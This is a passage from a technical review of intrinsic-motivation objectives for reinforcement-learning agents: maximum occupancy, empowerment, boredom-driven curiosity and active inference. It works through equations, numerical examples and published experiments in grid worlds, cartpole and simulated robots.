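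### Open space and the counting of actions

Suppose every state offers the same $n$ deterministic actions and the agent cannot die. Then every state has the value $\alpha\ln n/(1-\gamma)$ and every action leads to an equally good future, so the softmax gives all actions the same probability and the agent performs a random walk. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say the same about open space, and attribute the more interesting behaviour to obstacles, energy limits and absorbing states.

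Walls can be enough to change the behaviour, though it depends on how the designer counts actions. On the 3 by 3 grid used earlier, moves into walls count as actions, so a maximum occupancy agent with $\beta=0$ would walk at random. In their grid worlds, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead removed moves into walls from the list of available actions. On the small grid that leaves five actions in the centre, four at an edge and three in a corner, and a far-sighted agent then favours the centre:

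| Agent | Centre | Each edge cell | Each corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy, five actions everywhere | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Random walker, wall moves removed | 15.2% | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| Maximum occupancy, wall moves removed | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

*Long-run share of time in each cell, for $\gamma$ close to 1 and no noise.*

The last row matches the agent rewarded for effective empowerment in the previous section. When each available action leads to a different cell with certainty, the variety of the agent's actions equals the information they carry about the next state.

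Empowerment and maximum occupancy differ when several actions have the same effect. In a cell full of glue, where none of the five actions moves the agent, empowerment is 0, but a maximum occupancy agent still receives the full $\ln 5=1.61$ nats for varying which action it takes. With a hundred buttons that all ring the same bell, it would receive $\ln 100=4.61$ nats for varying which button it presses.

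### A choice between living and dying

An absorbing state changes the calculation because a dead agent has only one action left, which gives the state a value of zero.

Take a state with two actions. One is harmless and leads back to the same state, and the other is fatal. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ the Bellman equation becomes

$$V=\ln\left(e^{\gamma V}+1\right),$$

where $e^{\gamma V}$ is the weight of the harmless action and 1, or $e^0$, is the weight of the fatal one. The fatal action therefore has a probability of $1/(e^{\gamma V}+1)=e^{-V}$. At $\gamma=0.9$, starting from a guess of 0, repeated application gives 0.69, 1.05, 1.28 and eventually 1.80.

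| Discount factor | Value in nats | Probability of fatal action | Average steps until death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.165 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 3.40 | 0.033 | 30 |
| 0.999 | 5.25 | 0.005 | 191 |

An agent that gives no weight to the future is equally likely to choose the fatal action or the one that keeps it alive. The more weight it gives to the future, the less often it chooses the fatal action.

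At the optimum, both actions have the same total value. At $\gamma=0.9$, the fatal action gives $-\ln 0.165=1.80$ nats immediately and nothing afterwards. The harmless action gives only 0.18 immediately, because the agent takes it so often, but it preserves a future worth $0.9\times1.80=1.62$, for the same total of 1.80. The softmax makes each bad action just rare enough that its higher immediate reward offsets the future reward lost by taking it.

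A death rate of 16.5% per step is still high, because the agent in this world can vary its behaviour only by sometimes taking the fatal action. Adding a second harmless action makes survival more varied, which gives the agent more reason to avoid death. The equation becomes $V=\ln(2e^{\gamma V}+1)$, and the probability of the fatal action falls to about one in a thousand at $\gamma=0.9$ and about one in $10^{30}$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

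The same reasoning applies to the grid with one lethal corner. Every safe cell has at least four safe actions out of five, so its value at $\gamma=0.9$ is at least $10\ln 4$. An agent next to the corner therefore steps into it with probability at most $4^{-10}$, less than one in a million, whereas a random walker does so one time in five. In the rest of the grid the agent still moves almost at random.

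### Four rooms, a predator and two balancing acts

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) used a random walker and a survival agent as controls. The survival agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. It normally takes the best action for staying alive, but on a fixed share of steps it picks an action at random. They set this share so that the survival agent lived about as long on average as the maximum occupancy agent. Otherwise, either agent could have covered more ground simply by living longer.

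The first test used the four rooms from the previous section, with a reservoir of 100 units of energy and a gain of 10 units at the food. In episodes of 50,000 steps, the maximum occupancy agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every location unless the food gain was small. The survival agent could act at random on 45% of its steps and still live as long, but it spent most of its time near one food source and didn't cover the arena on average. The random walker died before it had explored much of the arena. With only five units of energy left, the maximum occupancy agent headed for the food with little or no variation, and in some cells its policy put nearly all the probability on a single action.

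This comparison is weaker because the survival agent in this world also received a tiny reward for reaching food. According to the paper's supplement, this was a hundred-thousandth of the reward for being alive and was added to break ties between equally good actions. A reward for survival alone does not distinguish between actions that keep the agent equally safe, and this agent chose at random among any that were still tied. Without the food reward, it might have wandered further from the food.

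The second test had no such bonus. A "mouse" shared a small arena with a "cat" that tended to move towards it, and the mouse had a home that the cat couldn't enter. The only food was in a corner outside the home, and an obstacle stood in the middle of the arena. The maximum occupancy mouse often drew the cat around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise almost equally often. The survival mouse, which acted at random on 6% of steps in the main setting, also lured the cat away like this, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The maximum occupancy mouse fled from the cat when its energy was high, but risked capture to reach the food when its energy was low.

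The cartpole gives the clearest contrast with empowerment. The survival agent, like the empowerment agent, kept the pole close to upright. The maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side through a wide range of angles and used much of the track, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. When they added random actions to the survival agent until its lifetime matched that of the maximum occupancy agent, its range hardly widened. This is probably because it was as likely to act randomly near the edge of the track as in the middle, so it had to stay well away from danger. The maximum occupancy agent's softmax lets behaviour vary freely where mistakes do little harm, but allows almost no variation where they would be fatal.

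In the first three tests, the agents had an exact model of their world. The fourth was the most demanding because a simulated four-legged robot had to learn from experience. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to a task reward, and set the task reward to zero. An episode ended if the robot's torso dropped too low or rose too high. After 300 rounds of 10,000 steps, the robot could stand and walk, and it sometimes jumped or spun. It travelled further than the survival agents, whose most common speed was close to zero.

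In a version with food, where the robot could also starve, it walked straight to the food and then roamed. It reached the food faster than the survival agents did. One of the five survival agents often failed to reach the food, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

In these results, the agents behave in varied ways and also survive for a long time, which a random policy can't do in such worlds. However, the results come from the inventors of the principle, and the learning experiment covers one body and five trained agents. The 2026 comparison by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote has similar results, but Moreno-Bote co-wrote both papers.

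### The noisy television

Agents that seek the unexpected can run into what researchers call the noisy-television problem. If such an agent finds a screen showing random static, it can collect reward forever by watching, because every frame is unpredictable, without learning or controlling anything. A maximum occupancy agent faces this danger whenever $\beta$ is above zero, because the second term of its objective rewards this kind of unpredictability.

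Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy. In that room, the agent jumped at random to a neighbouring cell or stayed where it was, whatever action it chose. Away from the walls there are nine equally likely outcomes, so each step in the noisy room adds $\beta\ln 9$ to the agent's reward. At $\beta=0.3$, one of the settings they used, this makes the maximum reward per step 30% higher than in an ordinary room.

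Agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more of their time in the noisy room, and agents with a higher $\gamma$ spent less. Higher-$\gamma$ agents spent less time there because an agent can't walk to food in a room where its moves have no reliable effect. As a simplified example, suppose an agent must choose between an ordinary room where it can live indefinitely and a noisy room that gives 30% more reward per step but where it starves after 100 steps. The noisy room is the better choice only if $1.3(1-\gamma^{100})>1$, which holds for $\gamma$ below about 0.985.

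Foresight therefore gives the agent a reason to leave the noisy room only because the noise is dangerous. If food were plentiful there, looking further ahead would give it no reason to leave. The experiment with the four-legged robot supports this reading. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added noise to half of the robot's arena, and the agents still learned to survive almost whole episodes. At 1% noise, agents with $\beta=0$ showed no clear preference for either half, and agents with a positive $\beta$ moved towards the noisy half. At 5% or 7% noise, which could more easily make the robot fall, agents with a low $\beta$ avoided the noisy half, but attraction to it still grew as $\beta$ rose.

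In the cartpole experiment, the agent's pushes failed with a certain probability on the right half of the track. With $\beta=0$, the agent avoided that side more as failures became more common. With $\beta=1$, it spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate. A push that always fails is as predictable as one that always works, so the extra entropy disappears at both extremes. The preference for noise could also shorten the agent's life considerably.

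The same term explains an experiment that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism. An agent shared a 5 by 5 arena with a "pet" that moved at random, and it could open or close a fence that confined the pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time with $\beta=0$ and almost always with $\beta=1$. In the middle of the open arena the pet has nine possible moves, which give $\ln 9=2.20$ nats of unpredictability per step. Behind the fence it has at most six, which give 1.79 nats. The objective rewards unpredictability whether it comes from a pet or from television static, so the agent would have treated another source of random noise behind the same fence in the same way.

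Setting $\beta=0$ removes the agent's attraction to noise, but the agent is then rewarded only for variety in its own choices and not for anything that happens in the world.

### Why entropy relative to a default policy is different

Many algorithms keep an agent's behaviour close to a default policy $\pi_0$ by penalising the difference between the two, measured as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

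This is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, minimising the penalty sounds like another way of maximising variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that it leads to completely different behaviour. Writing $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ for the number of actions available in state $s$,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=H(A\mid s)-\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|.$$

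The subtraction cancels the advantage of having more actions. An agent choosing evenly among nine actions scores $\ln 9-\ln 9=0$. An agent choosing evenly between two also scores zero, as does a dead agent with one action, since $\ln 1-\ln 1=0$. No state can score higher than zero, so the best policy is to act evenly at random everywhere, and dying does not lower the score. In the two-action example the agent would take the fatal action half the time, and in the four rooms such an agent soon died.

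Moving one term to the other side makes the difference plain:

$$H(A\mid s)=\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

With $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=1$, the maximum occupancy agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the number of actions available in its state, minus a penalty for departing from random behaviour. If it has nine actions in every living state and one when dead, the reward before the penalty is 2.20 nats for each step it stays alive. The survival agent in the experiments also earned a fixed reward per living step. The two agents differ mainly in where they act randomly, since the maximum occupancy agent is penalised for being predictable and so is predictable only where it needs to be.

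### Is there a hidden wish to survive?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues claim that their agents need neither rewards nor preferences. In their account, the agent eats and avoids danger only because a dead agent can't keep moving, so the framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct".

Kiefer argues that this instinct depends on an unstated constraint. He treats several theories of intrinsic motivation as forms of constrained entropy maximisation, in which an agent spreads its behaviour as widely as some condition allows. An empowered agent varies its actions, provided they have reliable effects. An active inference agent keeps its predictions broad, provided its observations remain probable under its model of the world, which includes the bodily states it has to stay within. The maximum occupancy principle appears to have no such condition.

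Kiefer's objection is based on the physics of death. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and total entropy rises even though the organism's own contribution falls. An agent that only maximised entropy should therefore favour death, other things being equal. Maximum occupancy agents avoid it because their designers have divided the world into actions and states in advance and decided that a dead agent has no actions to choose between. Kiefer thinks this division already includes the idea of a self to be preserved.

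The two-action example shows how much depends on this decision. If a dead agent keeps two actions, neither of which does anything, then with $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.9$ being dead is worth $\ln 2/(1-0.9)=6.93$ nats, the same as being alive, and the agent takes the fatal action half the time. If instead the dead agent has no choices but its remains drift at random among four conditions, then with $\beta=1$ death is worth 13.86 nats and the agent takes the fatal action on 72% of steps. Only this second case involves the physical disorder that Kiefer describes. Most of the experiments used $\beta=0$, as he notes, so they avoid that problem but depend even more on the list of available actions.

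The dependence is stranger for continuous actions, such as motor forces, because their entropy can be negative. A force spread evenly over a range of width 2 has an entropy of $\ln 2=0.69$ nats, but the same force measured in units four times as large covers a range of width 0.5 and has an entropy of $-0.69$ nats. If death scores zero in both cases, changing the units can make surviving score lower than dying.

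A defender of the principle can reasonably reply that an agent's available actions depend on its body, and that every model of an agent has to include facts about the body. This reply works well in the four rooms. An agent without energy can't move, which is roughly true of animals and robots, and the agent derives from that one fact when to eat, where to go and how much risk to take. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also found that agents with a smaller energy reservoir ate more often, although the objective had no term for food. The designer doesn't have to write separate rewards for eating, exploring and hiding, which saves a lot of work.

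The reply is weaker for the balancing tasks. A robot lying on the ground can still move its legs. It counts as dead only because the simulation ends the episode when its torso leaves a permitted range of heights. If fallen robots kept all their actions, then with $\beta=0$ every posture would have the same value, and the optimal policy would be to move the motors at random, whether the robot was standing or lying down. The robot learns to stay on its feet because the designers made falling end the episode. Similarly, the cartpole agent keeps its pole within 36 degrees of upright because the designers chose that limit.

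The paper's definitions also count against the strongest form of the claim. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define an extrinsic reward as one that depends on neither the agent's policy nor the probabilities of what happens next. The term $\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ fits that definition. Their agents get no reward for food or for being in any particular place, but their objective is mathematically the same as one that rewards every step spent in a state with many actions.

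Kiefer's case is also limited because it is a conceptual argument without experiments of its own, and VERSES, the company that employed him and funded the work, develops active inference, the main rival approach. He also disputes the finding that active inference agents settle on a single course of action. In a broader version of that theory, the agent minimises the average expected free energy of its policies minus the entropy of its choice among them, so it is also rewarded for varied behaviour. If he is right, the two approaches differ mainly in whether the designer writes the survival constraint into the objective as a preference or into the environment as a list of states the agent cannot leave.

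## Can a learning agent get bored, and is that a fault?

Neither empowerment nor the maximum occupancy principle lowers an agent's reward for a place because the place is familiar. Boredom does roughly that in people. *Boredom and curiosity*, a psychological review, describes boredom as pushing people away from monotonous information and curiosity as pulling them towards particular sources of information. An agent that stays in the best cell of its grid may do so because its objective contains nothing like boredom, even though it may look bored.

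Researchers use "boredom" in three ways. It can describe how an agent that stays put looks to an observer. It can mean that an intrinsic reward has faded because the agent has nothing left to learn. In a few models, it is an explicit signal that lowers the value of familiar outcomes, which sends the agent elsewhere. The greedy empowerment agent in the middle of its room is bored only in the first sense.

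### Rewards that fade and rewards that last

Empowerment, as Belikov notes, depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, but not on the agent's policy. It therefore doesn't fall when the agent revisits a cell. If the agent is still learning the dynamics, its estimate of empowerment will change, but a good estimate settles at the true value rather than at zero.

Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's model of the world, and therefore on its history. The simplest is prediction error, $\|s'-f(s,a)\|$, where $f$ is a forward model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Learning progress is the amount by which the error falls when the model learns from what happened:

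$$r=\|s'-f_{\text{old}}(s,a)\|-\|s'-f_{\text{new}}(s,a)\|.$$

Suppose the model's first prediction in some cell is wrong by 8 units and each visit halves the error. Elsewhere, a screen shows random static, and the error there stays at about 8 units however long the agent watches.

| Reward | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, centre of the small grid | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
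| Prediction error, learnable cell | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Learning progress, learnable cell | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Prediction error, static | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning progress, static | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Empowerment in bits, the other rewards in units of error.*

Both curiosity rewards fade in the learnable cell, but only learning progress avoids the noisy-television problem. The learning-progress rewards from repeating one transition add up to the first error minus the last, so this cell can yield at most 8 units in total unless the model forgets what it learned.

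Some rewards for gaining information never fade. Belikov gives the example of a fair die, where each throw gives the agent $\ln 6=1.79$ nats of information about how the die has landed. An agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world could throw it forever, whereas one rewarded for improving its model would soon stop because it would have nothing more to learn about how dice behave. Designers can also accidentally stop a novelty bonus from fading by rescaling it to the spread of the latest batch of experience. Belikov warns that tiny differences between nearly identical episodes then keep earning reward while the agent explores less and less.

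Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, call a motivation adaptive if the same situation can be more or less interesting at different moments in the agent's development, and fixed otherwise. Rewards that compare predictions with events, or goals with achievements, are typically adaptive when the agent learns, while rewards based on immediate relationships among sensors and motors are typically fixed. By this definition, empowerment with known dynamics is fixed.

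### Equilibrium and its opposite

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to build curiosity and boredom into learning agents in 1991. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2018) presents a later model in which boredom lowers the value of familiar outcomes. "Homeo-Heterostatic" refers to two classes of motivation in an earlier typology from *What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007). A homeostatic motivation counteracts disturbances until the agent reaches an equilibrium, at which point the motivation is satisfied. A heterostatic motivation, such as curiosity, pushes the agent out of equilibrium and keeps it from settling into habits.

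The equilibrium here can be a comfort zone of states that the agent predicts well, not only a bodily set point such as a target energy level. In their other paper, Oudeyer and Kaplan recount that psychologists in the 1950s tried to explain exploration as a drive like hunger. Critics objected that an animal doesn't explore to relieve a disturbance in its body.

Boredom combines the two classes of motivation. The agent has had enough of something, as with food, so it looks for something else. Yu and colleagues set out to show that the two can work together.

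### How the boredom model works

Yu and colleagues compare their model to a game of catch. The thrower is a policy with a forward model $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which predicts where each throw will go. The catcher is a second network, the meta-model $Q(s'\mid s)$, which predicts the next state without being given the action. Once the catcher can predict the usual throws, the game is dull until the thrower tries something new.

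The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. It acts and stores what happened.
2. It trains the forward model on samples from the store.
3. It updates its estimates of how much reward each state leads to.
4. It trains the meta-model to shrink the gap $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P(s'\mid s,a)\,\|\,Q(s'\mid s)]$. Yu and colleagues call this step devaluation, and it is their definition of boredom.
5. It takes as its reward the amount by which the gap has just shrunk, and adjusts its policy towards actions that bring more of this reward now and later.

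Suppose the agent can go left or right, both moves always succeed, and the forward model already knows this. The gap for an outcome is then $-\log_2$ of the probability that the meta-model gives it. The agent starts by going left repeatedly:

| Meta-model's probability for left | Gap for left | Reward | Gap for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3.00 | – | 0.19 |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
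| 7/8 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 3.00 |

*In bits. The reward is the fall in the left gap since the row above.*

Going left is now worth almost nothing, while going right has become worth up to 3 bits, so boredom and curiosity alternate. The agent could in principle go back and forth forever, earning reward each time the meta-model forgot the other outcome. Training on stored experience should limit this, because the samples include both moves.

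If the agent ends up choosing evenly and the meta-model gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, both gaps stay at 1 bit. This equals the agent's effective empowerment, the mutual information between its actions and the next state. Yu and colleagues show that, in general, the average gap equals this mutual information plus a penalty for the meta-model's remaining error. A reward for the gap would therefore give the agent 1 bit per step indefinitely, whereas a reward for shrinking the gap gives nothing once the meta-model has learned the outcome probabilities.

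Yu and colleagues argue that rewarding the gap itself would also narrow the agent's behaviour until it always took the same action. While the meta-model stays fixed, the agent does best by always taking the action with the largest gap. But as the meta-model learns to expect that action, the gap for that action shrinks, so the agent might switch between actions instead. None of their experiments includes an agent with this reward.

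### What the experiments found

The agents moved around a unit square in which one point attracted them and others repelled them. They could choose among 121 accelerations, with no task reward and no way to die. Each agent acted for 30,000 steps, then trained its forward model for another 30,000 steps on the data it had gathered. Yu and colleagues tested the model on transitions sampled evenly from the whole environment, including places the agents could hardly reach. They ran each type of agent 128 times.

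The study also tested four reduced versions of the boredom agent. The first was rewarded for learning progress, measured as the fall in error, although it is labelled "predictive error-driven". The second received rewards drawn at random from those the boredom agents had earned at the same time step, whatever it did. The third received random numbers with an average of zero as rewards. The fourth chose its actions at random.

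| Agent | Error after acting | Error after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 1.72% | 1.24% |
| Learning progress | 1.76% | 1.29% |
| Borrowed rewards | 1.76% | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | 2.06% | 1.63% |
| Random actions | 22.27% | 22.15% |
| Model trained on evenly sampled data | 0.84% | 0.84% |

*Average prediction error as a share of the largest distance between two points in the test data.*

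The boredom agent's advantage over the learning-progress agent is statistically clear ($p=0.00006$ after further training) but very small, about half the standard deviation among the learning-progress agent's own runs. The two agents explored equally well, as expected, since both received a reward that fades. The experiment compares two ways of getting bored and doesn't include an agent with a permanent reward, such as empowerment.

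The agent with borrowed rewards is more damaging to the theory, because it did almost as well even though its rewards had nothing to do with which states it had learned about. Even pure noise as a reward reduced the error from 22.1% to 1.6%, compared with 1.2% for boredom. The random walkers did badly because the attractor captured them. Any reward that keeps changing the policy may make an agent favour some direction for long enough to escape, although the agents with random rewards tended to get stuck against the walls. The results are therefore good evidence against acting at random in this environment, but weak evidence that devaluing familiar outcomes helps.

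The method is also hard to scale. In the journal version, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, calculating the gap relies on Gaussian predictions, and the computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables.

### A curiosity reward with a taste for the familiar

Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, start from information flowing in two directions. Empowerment measures the flow from the agent's actions to the world. Curiosity, in their account, concerns the flow from the world to the agent, which they measure by how much the agent's next action reveals about the state in which it takes that action. An approximation of this second quantity gives them the reward

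$$r=\|s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\|-\alpha\,\|s_{t+1}-k(s_t,a_t,a_{t+1})\|.$$

The first term is ordinary prediction error and is heterostatic. The second uses the error of an extended model $k$, which also takes the agent's next action as input. This error is small where the agent is familiar with both the state and the action it takes there, so subtracting it favours familiar places. Magrans de Abril and Kanai call this the homeostatic part, and $\alpha$ sets its weight, so only ordinary curiosity remains at $\alpha=0$.

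This homeostatic part pulls the agent towards the familiar, whereas boredom in the model by Yu and colleagues ends up driving the agent away from it. At $\alpha=1$, the agent earns a reward of 4 in a place where $f$ is wrong by 5 units and $k$ by 1, but nothing where both are wrong by 5. The reward is meant to send the agent to places that are hard but not hopeless to predict.

They tested this in three connected rooms, with ten-step episodes from random starting points and half of all actions chosen at random. The forward model became more accurate as they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 7, and at 7 the agent gathered around the doors, where movement is hardest to predict. The formula doesn't fully explain this. With $\alpha=7$, the place that earned 4 now earns $5-7=-2$, less than the 0 earned where both models are perfect. A hard-to-predict place earns more than 0 only if knowing the next action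 removes more than six-sevenths of the error.

Purely random behaviour also produced a better model, with a mean squared error of 0.67 against 0.87 for the best of these agents, though each setting had just three runs. Magrans de Abril and Kanai attribute this to the random starting points, which let a random walker sample every part of the rooms. They reduced the error to 0.55 by making 90% of the agent's actions random with $\alpha=7$, but they report no such run with $\alpha=0$, so the homeostatic part may not have contributed to the improvement. Curiosity did better in their second experiment, where every episode began in the bottom room. The random agent reached the top room only 145 times in 150,000 episodes, far less often than the curious agents at any value of $\alpha$.

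Magrans de Abril and Kanai used curiosity and empowerment in sequence instead of adding the two rewards. A curious agent first trained the forward model. A second agent then used that model to estimate its one-step empowerment, calculated as the spread of places that random actions would lead to minus the prediction error for its chosen action. Training the model first addresses the weakness described earlier, that an empowerment-driven agent with a partial model avoids places it doesn't yet understand. But the second agent learned to position itself near the doors, where its reward doesn't fade, so even with the better model it had no reason to move on.

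### When boredom helps

Whether boredom is a fault depends on what the agent is for. An agent that has to learn about its world needs some rewards to fade, or it may never leave the first good place it finds. But an agent that has to balance a pole needs a reward for keeping it upright that doesn't fade. If learning progress were its only reward, the agent would lose interest in the upright position once it became predictable, and might let the pole fall because it could still learn about falling.

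Boredom also helps only if the agent can switch to something better. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which people who reported boredom wrote less creative essays, but note that the participants weren't allowed to abandon the task. For an agent that has learned everything within reach, learning progress is close to zero everywhere and can't guide its choice of action. Yu and colleagues suggest that such an agent might save energy by ceasing to act, or might develop new behaviour, and they pursue the second possibility. The experiment made their agents stop acting after 30,000 steps, so the results don't show what a thoroughly bored agent would do.

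Belikov (2026) describes agents "camping on a toy", such as a switch with many settings that provides reward forever. He thinks this problem affects all rewards based on information and that changing the agent probably can't solve it, so he recommends scarce energy and competition from other agents. This seems too pessimistic about rewards for learning progress, which stop once the agent has mastered the switch, though his remedy could still help an agent that has run out of things to learn. He proposes experiments with a controllable toy and a noisy screen but reports no results. Few direct tests of boredom signals appear to exist from 2025 and 2026, and the experiments from 2018 are too small to settle whether an agent needs such a signal.

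## What do preferences over outcomes add?

Boredom drives an agent away from what it can already predict. Active inference assumes nearly the opposite, that an agent acts to avoid surprise. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines the surprise of an outcome $o$ as $-\log P(o)$, so an outcome with a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits. Such an agent might sit still, so researchers give it a prior preference over outcomes. Its behaviour then depends largely on what the designer puts into that preference and how the agent uses it.

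### The dark room

The dark-room objection to surprise minimisation is that an agent with no other objective should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there could surprise it. Animals, however, do go outside. If the agent has learned that the room is dark 99% of the time, each dark moment carries about 0.01 bits of surprise. Outside, where it might meet any of eight equally likely scenes, each moment carries 3 bits.

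The usual reply to the dark-room objection is that it uses the wrong distribution to measure surprise. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), the agent's model assigns higher probabilities to preferred outcomes. People have innate preferences for a body temperature around 37°C and certain oxygen and glucose levels, and experience can't revise them. Someone who stays in a dark room gets hungry, and hunger is surprising under this distribution even when it has become predictable. If the distribution gives hunger a probability of 1 in 64 and divides the rest equally among eight well-fed scenes outside the room, each hungry moment carries 6 bits of surprise and each scene outside carries about 3.

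The reply depends on the preferences staying fixed. Sajid and colleagues also describe agents that learn to prefer the outcomes they achieve, and so settle into a niche that may look poor when measured by reward. For example, an agent that learned its preferences in a dark room might come to prefer staying there.

Critics can also complain that the reply puts the answer into the prior. For organisms the reply is a fair explanation, since animals that preferred dark rooms would have left few descendants. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) lists other possible origins of preferences, such as social learning, as when birds of one region prefer a certain song. But an artificial agent has no evolved preferences, so its designer usually has to write them. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) concludes that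 this amounts to designing a reward function, and that minimising free energy doesn't produce goals by itself.

Sajid and colleagues concede part of this, since one can read the logarithm of a preference as a reward. But they think an active inference agent uses that reward differently. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent should visit states in proportion to their preferred probability. Whether it does so depends on a detail of the objective.

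### Risk and ambiguity

To choose an action, the agent predicts where the action will lead and calculates its expected free energy. For a single step,

$$G(a)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s'\mid a)\,\|\,P^*(s')\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s'\mid a)}\big[H(O'\mid s')\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} .$$

Here $Q(s'\mid a)$ is the agent's prediction of the next state and $P^*(s')$ is its prior preference. Risk is the gap between the two. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would remain even if it knew the state. It is high wherever the agent's senses work badly. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of reducing ambiguity by switching on a light in the dark.

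Suppose an agent in a dark room can stay or go into a lit kitchen that has food half the time. The agent's food sensor is no better than a coin flip in the dark, so the ambiguity there is 1 bit. In the kitchen the sensor is right nine times in ten, which lowers the ambiguity to 0.47 bits.

Let the preference be 3/4 for a kitchen with food, 1/8 for a kitchen without food and 1/8 for the dark room. Staying leads to the dark room with certainty, so its risk is $\log_2 8=3$ bits and its expected free energy is 4 bits. Going to the kitchen has a risk of

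$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{3/4}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/8}=0.71\text{ bits},$$

for a total of 1.18 bits, so the agent goes. Other preferences give different results:

| Preference | Stay in the dark | Go to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 on the kitchen with food | 3.00 + 1.00 = 4.00 | 0.71 + 0.47 = 1.18 |
| Equal on all three states | 1.58 + 1.00 = 2.58 | 0.58 + 0.47 = 1.05 |
| 3/4 on the dark room | 0.42 + 1.00 = 1.42 | 2.00 + 0.47 = 2.47 |

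*Risk plus ambiguity, in bits. The agent takes the action with the lower total.*

The last row supports the critics, because an agent that prefers the dark stays there. But the agent with equal preferences goes to the kitchen, because its senses work better there and it can't be sure what it will find. Expected free energy therefore partly answers the dark-room objection without relying on the prior. In 2019 simulations, Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a small navigation game. Their active inference agent still sought information, as did a Bayesian reinforcement learner, while a standard Q-learning agent did not.

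Ambiguity has a drawback as a motive, though, because it depends on how well the agent's senses work in a place and doesn't fall as the agent gets to know that place. Avoiding ambiguity gives the agent a reason to leave a dark room but not a lit one. Agents that are still learning how their world works can also have a term for novelty, which fades with experience.

### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

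Torresan and colleagues (December 2025) tested how the form of the preference changes behaviour. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one state, while a soft one spreads it across states, here according to their distance from the goal. With goal shaping, the designer also specifies a different preference for each time step, which lays out a route.

Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes. Each agent started in the top left cell of a 3 by 3 grid and had four moves to reach the bottom right. Six of the 256 possible sequences of moves succeed. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what each move did.

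| Preference | Success at reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, unshaped | Sharp drop around episode 50, then usually at least 60% |
| Hard, unshaped | Smaller drop around episode 50, then usually at least 60% |

The hard, shaped preferences in effect gave agents the solution, so they settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without shaping failed more often but eventually found all six routes, which might help them if something blocked one. Among the agents without shaping, those with soft preferences did only marginally better than those with hard ones.

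The unshaped agents fail because risk compares two distributions, and a vague prediction can be closer to a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong cell is. With a hard preference of 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each other cell, a familiar route that passes through three other cells before reaching the goal incurs 6.64 bits at each of them, for a total risk of 20 bits. For a route it has never tried, the agent might consider all nine cells equally likely at every step. The risk is then 2.75 bits per step, or 11 bits over four steps, so the unknown route scores better than the one that works. With hard, shaped preferences, a route that matches all four targets has a total risk of 0.5 bits.

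Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore. They suggest that softer preferences limit its harmful effects, but this small example doesn't support that. With a completely flat preference, the unknown route has a risk of 0 and the familiar one 12.7 bits, a wider gap than before. The agents in the study were partly protected because they also penalised routes with uncertain outcomes and combined all 256 sequences to choose each move.

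### Why the best policy is deterministic

The 2024 comparison covered earlier found that an agent minimising expected free energy kept to a small part of its world. In the same paper, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that its optimal policy is deterministic. The proof works backwards from the final step. With one action left, the agent's objective is

$$G(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,c(s,a),$$

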